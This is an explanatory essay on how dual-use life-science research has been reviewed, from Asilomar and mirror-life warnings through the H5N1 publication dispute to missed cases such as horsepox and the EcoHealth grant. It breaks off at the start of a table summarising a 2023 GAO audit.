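Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that some scientists argued at the time that recombinant DNA experiments posed no risk, and that by 2004 the overwhelming view was that they were correct. In the thirty years after the Asilomar meeting, scientists did hundreds of millions of these experiments, and nobody documented a hazard to public health.

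The precautions could explain the absence of accidents in the first few years but not in the later ones, because in July 1981 most of the research became exempt from them. The relaxation was, in effect, a very large test of whether the rules had been necessary. If 100 million similar experiments cause no accident, the chance of an accident in each is very probably below 3 in 100 million. This assumes that people would notice an accident and trace it to its source.

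The evidence also covers only the kinds of experiment that scientists did in large numbers, mostly with a weak laboratory strain, so it doesn't show that every experiment on the 1974 list was safe. The 1974 group was wrong about the technique in general, but the Fink report and the policy of July 2026 both include the first type of experiment on its list, which gives bacteria resistance to useful antibiotics.

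In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the RAC, defends the group's decision to speak up. He argues that scientists in 1973 or 1975 had no firm basis for estimating the harm, and that they knew laboratory workers had caught diseases from microbes before. In his view, the meeting and the RAC together delayed the research by two or three years at most, and some of that delay was prudent.

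Others involved were less content. Maxine Singer, one of the earliest advocates of caution, worried by 1979 that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly and that the RAC was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulator. Fredrickson complained that the restrictions had made it harder to discover the real risks. Berg preferred not to answer when someone asked whether he regretted raising the alarm, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

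Walters seems right about the pause, which lasted about seven months and led to a meeting at which scientists agreed on safeguards, including weakened strains that they had yet to develop. The delay after Falmouth is much harder to defend. The experts agreed in June 1977 that K-12 was harmless, but NIH did not exempt research with it until July 1981. Most of the avoidable burden came from those four years, and a revision procedure in the original guidelines could have prevented much of it.

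### What the meeting left out

The participants at Asilomar discussed accidents, but not whether somebody might use gene splicing to make a weapon, whether it would be right to alter human genes, or what modified crops might do to the environment. Berg says these possibilities were still far off, whereas scientists were about to do the risky-looking experiments. The organisers expected others to deal with the other issues as they became pressing.

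For human gene therapy this worked fairly well. The RAC took on the reviews in the 1980s, before the first authorised experiment in 1990. Weapons received much less attention. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). In June 1982 the RAC considered adding to the guidelines a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons, but decided that the treaty already covered this. The Soviet Union, which had joined the treaty, was then secretly running a huge biological weapons programme. A clause in an American funding agency's rules would hardly have stopped it. The committee could do little about people who meant harm, because its methods were designed for scientists who wanted to be safe.

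The public was also absent from the meeting. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of critical scientists. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. The first RAC consisted of 14 scientists, and it added two lay members in 1976 at its own suggestion. By the end of 1978 it had 25 voting seats, at least six of them for people with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes and the environment. Fredrickson had doubted that lay members could follow the science, but later decided they had helped calm the politics.

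### A warning about organisms that do not exist

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their DNA from "right-handed" components and their proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite form throughout. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because all the molecules would have to switch at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

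For years, creating mirror life looked like an attractive project. Drug makers could use it to produce long-lasting medicines, and natural viruses could not infect it. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the book *Regenesis*, by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis, presented mirror life as a naturally contained system that would not interact with other organisms.

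In December 2024 Church and 37 other scientists argued that this same isolation made mirror bacteria extraordinarily dangerous. They published their warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), in *Science* alongside a 300-page technical report. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so many immune defences would probably fail against mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked inside people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that normally limit bacteria might not stop it either, so it could persist in the environment and repeatedly infect new hosts. The group could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species, including humans.

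These are predictions, and the group says its analysis is uncertain, but some of the evidence is experimental. Mirror proteins resist the processing that normally alerts the immune system, and they do not reliably trigger antibodies. Applying these findings on single proteins to a whole living bacterium is an inference.

The group also considered whether scientists could make mirror bacteria safely, for example by making them depend on a nutrient that does not occur in nature. This was essentially Brenner's solution at Asilomar. Adamala and colleagues reject it because evolution or human error could defeat the safeguard, and because someone with a contained version could fairly easily remove it. The 1975 meeting had left such deliberate misuse aside. A more recent review, *Microbial Primer*, likewise concludes that neither containment nor countermeasures could reduce the risk to an acceptable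 level.

### How the researchers changed their plans

Several of the authors had long aimed to create mirror bacteria, and most of the group doubted at first that the danger was serious. Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist and the first author, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. The group recommended that nobody be allowed to try to create mirror bacteria, that funders refuse to support such work, and that governments consider controls on a few key components, such as a complete mirror genome.

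The group wanted research on mirror molecules to continue without new restrictions, along with most work on non-mirror synthetic cells. Chemists can make mirror molecules without a mirror organism, and these molecules may lead to useful drugs. A scientist who accepts the warning therefore gives up the distant goal of making a mirror organism but can keep most of a research programme.

The group estimated that that goal was at least ten years away. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the authors, called it "quite some ways off" in *The story of mirror life* (2025), which gives a range of 10 to 50 years. The range is wide because nobody knows how many of the remaining steps will be hard.

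### Objections and later assessments

Some scientists think the discussion of mirror bacteria has become one-sided. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* (2026) argues that most of it has focused on danger, although the bacteria also offer opportunities and their behaviour remains uncertain. At a Japanese symposium described in *Mirror life at the crossroads* (2026), one speaker argued that creating mirror life would greatly speed up the search for new drugs and materials, and presented estimates of the economic gains. Participants also discussed the risks and possible regulation.

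A more scientific objection is that a mirror bacterium might struggle to compete with ordinary ones for food, because many nutrients are left- or right-handed. Adamala and colleagues accept that this would be a disadvantage, but they think that nature and hosts contain enough nutrients without a handedness for it to grow. The forecast depends heavily on the balance between poorer food and fewer natural enemies, which is very hard to work out on paper. That difficulty is a good reason to doubt the most extreme scenario, but it doesn't justify making the organism. The group had asked for evidence that the danger was not extraordinary, and uncertainty about the outcome doesn't provide it.

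Official and academic reviewers have mostly agreed with the warning about mirror life. The UK's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting on it in January 2025, and Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations that September, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. UNESCO's bioethics committee also raised the risks in 2025, and scientists discussed them at meetings in Paris and Manchester. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) applied a method they had developed for weighing gain-of-function experiments and concluded that mirror molecules are worth pursuing but that the risks of mirror organisms currently far outweigh the benefits.

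These reviews add less independent support than one might expect from their number, because they draw on much the same evidence as the original report and no one has been able to observe a mirror bacterium. They still matter because specialists who did not write the warning examined it and found no obvious flaw.

### The funding bar of July 2026

Nineteen months after the warning, the United States Government stopped federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It did so in a footnote to the policy of 20 July 2026. The footnote counts creating these organisms as one way of making a biological agent more harmful. Strictly, the ban applies only if the project could also cause serious harm to society. A scientist who thought mirror bacteria harmless could argue that the ban does not apply, but would be unlikely to persuade an agency.

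The ban is narrower than what Adamala and colleagues recommended. They wanted the work prohibited for everyone, whoever paid for it, but under this policy a company or a foreign laboratory without federal money can still legally try. The footnote also doesn't mention mirror genomes or complete sets of mirror proteins. A project openly aimed at making a mirror organism would presumably be banned from the start, but one that made the same components for another purpose might not be.

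For now the bar holds back little research, because no laboratory is close to making a mirror organism. Its value will depend on whether it lasts until one is close and whether other countries adopt something similar.

### What made the two alarms possible

Both groups could describe how the harm would happen. Pollack named a virus, a bacterium and a route into the human body. Adamala and colleagues named the defences that a mirror bacterium would escape. Other scientists can check a specific mechanism, and a group that has one can ask for a narrow restriction. Berg's committee asked scientists to halt two types of experiment, and the mirror-life group asked them to stop pursuing one goal. But a specific mechanism can still be wrong, as the Falmouth workshop showed.

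It also helped that few laboratories were involved. In 1974 seven scientists who met for a day could speak with authority to most of the people able to do the experiments, and NIH paid for the great majority of the work. Even so, the agreement did not hold for long without formal rules. Fredrickson recalls that by the spring of 1976 scientists were becoming less willing to keep their voluntary commitments. The techniques were spreading quickly, and every month of waiting gave competitors a chance to get ahead. Restraint would be easier to maintain for mirror life, since building it would take large investments and several major advances, and few groups have tried.

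Perhaps the most important factor was who raised the alarm. Berg believes that the public trusted the 1974 group because its members had every reason to want the research to continue. Church and Adamala also had every reason to want their research to continue. Their colleagues would have found it easier to dismiss outsiders making the same arguments as ignorant or hostile. But insiders can miss risks outside their expertise. The molecular biologists of 1975 knew a lot about DNA and too little about infection. The mirror-life group included immunologists, ecologists and specialists in plant and animal disease, which makes a similar error less likely.

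### Why only the first can be scored

Scientists could test the fears of 1974 because the organisms already existed and the tests could begin with weak strains in secure rooms. Each reassuring result justified slightly looser rules, under which scientists gained more experience. If something had gone wrong early on, it would probably have affected a few laboratory workers, and NIH could have tightened the rules again.

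There is no equivalent first step for mirror bacteria. If the warning is correct, even one small escape could be irreversible. Researchers can still study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, as Adamala and colleagues suggest. This work could show that the warning was exaggerated, for instance if immune systems handled mirror molecules well. It could also make the warning more convincing, but fully confirming it would require seeing how a living mirror bacterium spreads, which nobody will be able to do if governments keep the prohibition in place and it works.

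## What happened when the danger was noticed only at publication?

Berg's group and the scientists who warned about mirror life spoke up before anyone had done the experiments they feared. In two influenza cases, in 2005 and 2011, officials asked for a security review only after the scientists had finished the work and sent their papers to journals. NSABB unanimously cleared the 2005 papers, which were on the 1918 influenza virus. It reversed its position on the 2011 papers, which were on bird flu, and its members ended up divided over one of them.

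### The 1918 influenza virus

The 1918–19 flu pandemic killed an estimated 50 million people. In 2005 scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reconstructed the virus that caused it, and a team at the Armed Forces Institute of Pathology finished sequencing its genome. Every mouse the CDC team infected died, some within three days, according to CIDRAP News' *Scientists recreate 1918 flu virus, see parallels with H5N1* (2005). *Science* and *Nature* were preparing to publish the results when the health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) look at them first.

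The board had held its first meeting only that June. In September it met in closed session and agreed unanimously that the benefits of publishing far outweighed the risks. According to its published minutes (NSABB 2005), it also asked the authors to explain the health benefits and to say more about their safety precautions. In *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*, Fauci and Gerberding (2005) defended the decision for the two federal health agencies they led. They argued that the techniques were already available to anyone who had the means and wanted to use them, and that the world urgently needed more research because bird flu was spreading in Asia. Richard Ebright, a bacteriologist at Rutgers University, objected that the CDC team had shown others how to make "perhaps the most effective bioweapons agent now known".

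The board's advice may have made little difference. *Science*'s editor, Donald Kennedy, said he could and would have published whatever the board decided, because a presidential directive allowed unclassified research to be published (Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*). Amy Patterson, the NIH official who ran the board, said the journals had found the timing inconvenient. She concluded that planning for how to communicate such work had to start much earlier, but six years later that had still not happened.

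### How NIH came to fund the bird flu experiments

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily from person to person, and health officials wanted to know whether it ever could. In 2006 an expert panel advising NIH made that question a research priority. NIH then commissioned several projects, including one from Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and one from Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalls that its members paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface" (Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*).

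Paul Keim, a microbiologist who was NSABB's acting chair in 2011 and 2012, thinks the projects should have been flagged earlier. They set out to change which hosts the virus could infect and how easily it spread, both of which were on the Fink report's list. In 2007, NSABB had advised the government to have researchers and institutions flag such work at the earliest stage, but Rappert notes that the board was still waiting for an official response in late 2011.

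Nobody seems to have broken a rule. Fouchier's laboratory had to meet both Dutch and American requirements and raised its containment level for the project, according to Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who helped write the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity (*Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, Arms Control Law, 2015). Fouchier sat on the advisory board for the code and believed that his research complied with it. But the laboratory rules dealt mainly with containing the virus, and the code encouraged scientists to think about misuse but did not specify which experiments were unacceptable.

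### Five and a half weeks of deliberation

In September 2011 Fouchier told a conference in Malta that he had produced an H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* places this remark at the start of the public controversy. Kawaoka's virus also spread between ferrets, but it was a hybrid of H5N1 and a milder flu strain. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

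Susan Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge on NSABB, writes in *H5N1* that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department, which asked the board for advice. On 12 October couriers began delivering copies to eight members, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The rest of the board soon joined the review. Over five and a half weeks the members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls.

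On 21 November the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and data that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government would give these details to scientists and health officials who needed them. NSABB had never before recommended restricting a paper. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked the idea at first but decided that the experiments were too easy to repeat and that the board should not "put a recipe out there".

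The members explained their reasoning in *Science* in January, in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They had agreed unanimously that the possible harm was unusually large and exceeded the benefits of full publication. They did not estimate the likelihood of misuse, which they admitted was hard to judge because it depended on the intentions and abilities of people who might want to do harm.

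The health department accepted the advice in December and passed it on to the authors and editors as a request. The journals held the papers back.

### The researchers' moratorium

On 20 January 2012 about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that for 60 days they would stop trying to make highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals, and stop all experiments with H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. NIH and other US agencies that did or funded such research agreed to observe the pause. The researchers later extended it while American and Dutch officials reviewed the laboratory precautions, and it lasted about a year.

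NSABB members called the situation "another Asilomar-type moment". The comparison is generous, because by 2012 two teams had already made the viruses people were worried about. The moratorium could delay further work and gave governments time to talk, but the dispute over the two papers continued.

### Why redaction proved unworkable

In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people, most of them flu researchers, to Geneva to look for a practical solution. They read both papers in full and redacted form under tight security and concluded that redaction was "not viable". Somebody would have had to decide who qualified to see the missing details, send those details to laboratories in many countries and keep them secret there. The participants also thought knowledgeable scientists could work out what the editors had removed, because the methods were not new.

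This second point limits what redaction could have achieved even with a good distribution system. Redaction reduces the added risk of misuse from full publication only to the extent that people bent on misuse can't obtain or reconstruct the missing details. A skilled virologist may have been almost certain to manage it. The less skilled people whom a published recipe might help most would have been less likely to, so redaction could still have been worth something if anyone had been able to carry it out.

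American officials had promised a system for sharing the details but could not build one. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that "no agency was willing to take it on". Francis Collins, the director of NIH, told the board that export-control rules and other countries' freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set one up quickly. Redaction could also endanger an agreement, concluded only in 2011, under which countries share samples of flu viruses. To officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, it looked as if the United States was withholding information they needed.

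### What changed before the second vote

NSABB met again at NIH on 29 and 30 March 2012. The members read the revised manuscripts in silence for two hours and then questioned the authors.

Both teams had added material on the benefits of the research and their safety measures. Fouchier had also clarified that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died, and that it killed only animals given extremely high doses directly, as *Science*'s editor, Bruce Alberts, explained in CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). This was much less alarming than the account in Malta. The board also received a classified security briefing and saw unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in nature. The data suggested that health officials could use knowledge of particular mutations to monitor the virus.

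Redaction was also no longer a practical option, so the members could only recommend publishing each paper in full or not publishing it at all.

The NSABB voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. According to the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority considered the data "not immediately enabling" because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air. The majority also expected the results to help surveillance and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation on flu. But the board added that Fouchier's paper should leave out any further information that would enable someone to build such a virus.

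It is hard to tell how much of the reversal came from new evidence and how much from the lack of an alternative. The clarification about the ferrets gave the board reason to think the risk was lower. But Keim and several other members said afterwards that they would still have preferred to publish the papers with controlled access to some data. The vote on Kawaoka's paper was unanimous, so at least some members must have voted for an outcome they considered second best.

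### The case of the six dissenters

The six who voted against Fouchier's paper thought it would directly help someone misuse the research in the near term. His virus spread between ferrets, and it seemed to the six as pathogenic as the original H5N1 strain, which was known to kill people. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said nothing presented at the meeting had persuaded him that the virus was less virulent or transmissible than he had thought.

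They also doubted the benefits, because the virus might evolve quite differently in nature and searching for the laboratory mutations could distract health officials from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance was too weak to spot a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread. The objection about surveillance seems strong, because the majority's case for the benefits relied heavily on better surveillance. Maher, in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, mentions an analysis by *Nature* suggesting that surveillance programmes needed other kinds of support before they could use such data.

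### Complaints about the meeting

In April one of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, sent Patterson a letter that somebody leaked to the press. He wrote that the agenda was "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", though he did not allege a sinister motive. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) gives his main complaints:

- the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves;
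- nobody from front-line bird flu surveillance spoke;
- the security briefing was "useless", partly because it ignored careless scientists who might repeat the experiments without proper precautions.

He added that Fouchier had told the meeting about another mutation, not in the manuscript, which would raise the same problem in his next paper.

CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that Patterson rejected the charges point by point. She had sent members the draft agenda a week before the meeting, and NIH could find no comments on it from Osterholm. Officials from the agriculture department and WHO had represented surveillance, and many members had told her the briefing was thorough. Osterholm said he had recommended other experts, but Patterson said NIH had received no such suggestions.

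Outsiders can't settle that disagreement, but Relman separately said that the process felt unbalanced and that he had too little time to assess new data that no one had peer reviewed. There was also an institutional problem even if no one acted in bad faith, because NIH had commissioned the research, managed the board, organised the meeting and funded some members' laboratories. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, admitted that the risk of offending his funder had crossed his mind, but said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had paid for the experiments, called the idea of retaliation "preposterous". Ehrlich, another dissenter, later proposed replacing NSABB with a presidential commission with its own staff and budget, and limiting a funding agency's role in discussions of research it had paid for.

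Collins (2012) announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. Fouchier also needed permission from his own government.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had been taken by surprise. Many officials wanted to stop the publication, but their only legal tool was export control, which exists to prevent the spread of weapons. In March 2012 the health minister told parliament that Fouchier needed a licence to send detailed information about the virus outside the European Union. Fouchier claimed the exemption for fundamental research in the EU rules. At other times he had described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines, which made the claim less convincing.

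Fouchier first planned to publish without a licence, risking up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He then applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). *Science* published the paper in June.

Erasmus went to court to establish that scientists do not need export licences for their articles. A district court sided with the government in September 2013. In mid-2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, holding that the lower court should not have heard the case because Erasmus already had its licence. That left open whether the government had been entitled to demand one. Van der Bruggen says that most people involved assume the requirement still applies.

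Unlike NSABB, the Dutch government could back its demand with criminal penalties, but it stepped in no earlier. Export law also fits scientific publishing badly. Van der Bruggen points out that an article in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, although readers around the world could see it within minutes. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had recommended a permanent, independent commission that scientists could consult at any stage of a project. The government rejected the recommendation in October 2014, saying that its own offices had enough expertise.

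### Why late review has little leverage

When the manuscripts reached NSABB, the viruses were already in laboratory freezers. The WHO group saw no point in destroying them, because scientists could use them in further research. The conference audience in Malta knew the main result, and editors and referees had read the details. Two teams had made such viruses by different routes. They had found some of the same mutations, Fouchier said in CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). Suppressing either paper would have left the other team's knowledge intact.

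The board could still influence the wording, but it wanted to publish the most important fact, that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, because governments needed to know it. Anyone planning to misuse the research would also learn from it that an attempt could succeed.

Late intervention also harms researchers more than a funder's rejection of their proposal would, because a government that blocks a paper takes away years of finished work from people who followed the rules. That loss makes Fouchier's initial defiance and his employer's lawsuit easier to understand. Tom Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre in Baltimore, said that deciding at the start would be fairer to the scientists, their institutions, the journals and the board itself.

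Nobody raised dual-use concerns in 2006, even though NIH was paying to find out whether the virus could become transmissible between mammals. An early reviewer would not have known the results, and Van der Bruggen says that even Fouchier's team was surprised to succeed. But a reviewer could have seen from the aim alone that success might be dangerous. Van der Bruggen recommends that assessment begin at the funding stage and continue throughout a project.

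Early review would also have left more room for changes. Kawaoka's paper passed without dissent largely because his hybrid virus was less dangerous than Fouchier's. Before funding Fouchier, NIH could have asked whether a milder strain would answer the same question, or agreed with him how to handle an alarming result. Virologists might have disagreed about whether the milder strain was good enough, but they would have argued about it before the more dangerous virus existed. The National Academies concluded in 2017 that intervening early was likely to be more effective than intervening at publication.

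An early review might not have changed the project. NIH wanted the answer enough to commission the research, and the same officials might have approved it unchanged. The government released its DURC policy on the first day of the March meeting. Keim welcomed it less warmly than Inglesby did, because it did not require the review to include anyone without a stake in the research.

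## Which risky research did reviewers miss, and why?

NIH paid for the H5N1 experiments and could have flagged them when it read the proposals. Other research escaped review because the results surprised the scientists, the money came from sources the reviewers didn't oversee, the wording of a rule let the work through, or the reviewers knew only what the scientists had told them. Research counts as a miss only if it was seriously dangerous, and people still dispute whether some of the best-known cases were.

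### A result nobody was looking for

Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, who led the mousepox study in Canberra, expected their change to the virus to make it a better contraceptive for mice. Instead, the change weakened the mice's defences against the virus. Biosafety reviewers would have had little reason to worry beforehand, because mousepox does not infect people and the team was not studying smallpox.

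Two other Canberra immunologists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued in a 2001 letter, *Creation of Killer Poxvirus Could Have Been Predicted*, that the team should have expected the result because earlier research on how mice fight such viruses had pointed to it. They may be right, but they already knew the result when they wrote. If experienced poxvirus researchers did not expect it, a general biosafety committee was unlikely to.

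Sam Weiss Evans argues in *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology) that such surprises should be expected. American oversight spends most of its resources on research officials already know might be concerning, so new dangers tend to appear where hardly anyone is looking. He cites a drug company whose researchers used AI to predict whether molecules were toxic. They had worked with neurotoxins, but the possibility of misuse "had never previously struck" them until a security conference invited them to speak about it.

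Evans wants researchers and funders to treat all research as dual-use and to look for security problems throughout a project. This would be useless as a rule for reviewers, because it gives them no way to decide what to examine first. It is more convincing as advice about training, since the scientists doing the work will usually be the first to see an odd result.

### Horsepox and private money

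In January 2018 David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had synthesised horsepox, a virus that may no longer exist in nature. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, paid for the work because it wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox is not considered a serious threat to people, but it is related to smallpox. Several biosecurity specialists objected that the paper would encourage others to think they could recreate smallpox too. Evans replied that scientists already knew this was possible and that governments had to plan for it.

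No US agency had funded the project, so US funding rules did not apply. They would probably not have covered it anyway, because horsepox was not among the 15 agents on the DURC list. Canadian law covers such work regardless of who funds it. A WHO committee on smallpox research heard about the synthesis in November 2016, more than a year before publication. According to the committee's report, the team had sought approval beforehand, but the authorities may not have fully appreciated the significance of the work. Private funding therefore explains only part of this case, because regulators with authority over a project must also recognise its risks.

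Oversight in the United States has limited reach. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit of the health department's oversight of research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, found that White House officials could not say how much of this research was privately funded. They had aimed the 2017 guidance at federally funded work because they understood that the federal government funded most of the research. Only the Federal Select Agent Program covered wholly private laboratories, and only those that held listed agents. The health department had no power to license other new laboratories and might not know they existed. In 2009, GAO had recommended that a single body regularly evaluate the country's high-containment laboratories, but the White House disagreed.

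### The coronavirus grant to EcoHealth Alliance

In May 2014 NIH awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would begin to infect people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which carried out experiments. That October the White House paused funding for work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals.

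In May 2016 EcoHealth reported that its Chinese partners had already made two hybrid viruses related to SARS, and it proposed further experiments. NIH staff asked whether the pause applied. U.S. Right to Know, a group critical of the research, obtained their emails through a lawsuit and describes them in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. Peter Daszak, who led the project, told NIH that the hybrids were only "SARS-like" and that the virus they were based on had never been shown to infect people. He did not mention that a study published three months earlier had concluded that this group of viruses could infect people directly.

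On 30 June an NIH official asked more than a dozen colleagues for their concerns. One branch chief replied that the SARS-like work was "technically not covered by the pause", and several others agreed. NIH sent its approval on 7 July, on the condition that EcoHealth stop and notify NIH immediately if any of the hybrids showed a tenfold increase in growth. Afterwards, one committee member was still asking whether somebody needed to approve the Wuhan laboratory's safety level.

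After the P3CO framework replaced the pause in 2017, NIH considered the grant again and did not refer it to the health department. NIH officials explained to GAO that the newly discovered bat viruses did not count as potential pandemic pathogens because nobody had shown that they could infect humans. The officials also did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more virulent or transmissible in humans.

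The first reason shows a serious flaw in P3CO's definition. The grant's purpose was to find out which bat viruses might threaten people, but P3CO covered only pathogens already likely to do so. Research designed to discover a threat could therefore fall outside the framework until it had found one.

The limit on growth did not work well either, because NIH depended on EcoHealth to report any breach. HHS OIG (2023), the health department's inspector general, found that EcoHealth's fifth annual report was due in September 2019 and that NIH did not follow up until July 2021. NIH then concluded that the report described growth EcoHealth should have disclosed immediately. EcoHealth disputes that the report was late and that it showed enhanced growth. The inspector general found no evidence that EcoHealth had fully uploaded the report in 2019, but did not judge the science.

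Critics say NIH broke its own rules. Richard Ebright, who had also criticised the 1918 influenza paper, called the approval a "clear violation of the Pause". According to the Congressional Research Service, others reply that the experiments did not enhance transmissibility, because the original virus could already infect human cells. The wording of the pause allowed both readings. The way NIH reached its decision is harder to defend, since the committee settled a difficult question by email in a week and relied heavily on the applicant's assurances. In 2025 the health department barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for at least five years.

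### The unresolved origin of COVID-19

The viruses in these experiments were genetically too different from the COVID-19 virus to have given rise to it, as even U.S. Right to Know acknowledges. NIH therefore handled the grant poorly whether or not the pandemic began in a laboratory. Whether other research in Wuhan caused the pandemic is still disputed.

An international group of 27 experts concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggested that the virus that causes COVID-19 came from animals, either directly from bats or through another species (WHO, 2025). But China had not supplied hundreds of early viral sequences, details of animals sold at Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses had to remain open. Health Policy Watch reported that the group's chair called the idea of deliberate laboratory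 manipulation "largely unsupported". Twenty-three of the original members restated their position in *COVID's origins* in February 2026. They wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence pointed to animals, but that without more data nobody could be certain when, where or how the virus first infected people.

American politicians have reached firmer and conflicting conclusions. In December 2024 the majority report of a House subcommittee found that the Covid-19 virus had probably emerged from a laboratory or research accident, while the minority found both a laboratory and a natural origin plausible. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released documents that she said showed Anthony Fauci had influenced intelligence assessments of the virus's origin (IANS, *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified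 documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments*, 2026). Even if correct, her allegation would not establish where the virus came from, because it concerns how officials formed their views.

WHO's experts may also have lacked relevant evidence. When they reported in 2025, neither they nor WHO had seen other governments' intelligence reports, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. Based on the published science, an animal origin seems more likely, but a laboratory accident remains possible. If a laboratory accident did cause the pandemic, the research behind it was by far the most harmful on record that reviewers missed. Any estimate of the total harm from missed research therefore depends almost entirely on how the pandemic began.

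### When reviewers depend on what scientists tell them

In October 2022 scientists at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid of the original COVID-19 virus and the Omicron variant. The hybrid killed 80 per cent of the mice infected with it, while the original virus killed all the mice it infected and Omicron killed none. An official at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that had supported some of the team's research, said the university should have discussed the plan with the institute first. The university answered that it had paid for the experiments itself, that its biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved them, and that the hybrid was less deadly than the original virus.

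Whether this was a miss depends partly on which virus the hybrid is compared with. It was more lethal than Omicron but less lethal than the virus that started the pandemic. The mice were also unusually vulnerable to the disease, so their death rates are weak evidence of what would happen in people. But NIAID's complaint was that nobody had told it about the work beforehand, so it had no chance to make this judgement in advance.

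The select-agent rules did not apply to the study. GAO explains that officials had kept the COVID-19 virus off the list because listing it would have forced hospitals and vaccine developers to meet the programme's reporting and security requirements during the pandemic. The law allows emergency exemptions, but only for up to 60 days. Officials did list hybrids of the COVID-19 and SARS viruses in November 2021, after an official at a research institution voluntarily told them about a planned experiment. This suggests that voluntary reporting can work.

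Another dispute concerned NIH's own laboratories. In 2022 Bernard Moss, an NIH virologist, told *Science* magazine about a planned experiment to learn why one type of mpox virus is deadlier than another. Other scientists feared it could make the milder type, then spreading around the world, more lethal. In June 2024 Republican staff of a House committee reported that an NIH biosafety board had approved such an experiment in 2015, and accused the health department of misleading Congress about it. NIH said the experiment had never taken place. If so, nobody created a dangerous virus, but Congress still struggled to find out what NIH had approved. NIH did not require its internal dual-use committee to check proposals from its own scientists for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens until September 2022.

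### What GAO's 2023 audit found

GAO examined the P3CO framework between September 2021 and January 2023. Its auditors read policies and grant records, questioned officials, and interviewed nine experts and an organisation of biosafety officers. They judged the framework against five elements of effective oversight. GAO had earlier applied these elements to nuclear safety and high-containment laboratories, where accidents are rare but can do great harm.

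| Element | What GAO found |
|---|---|
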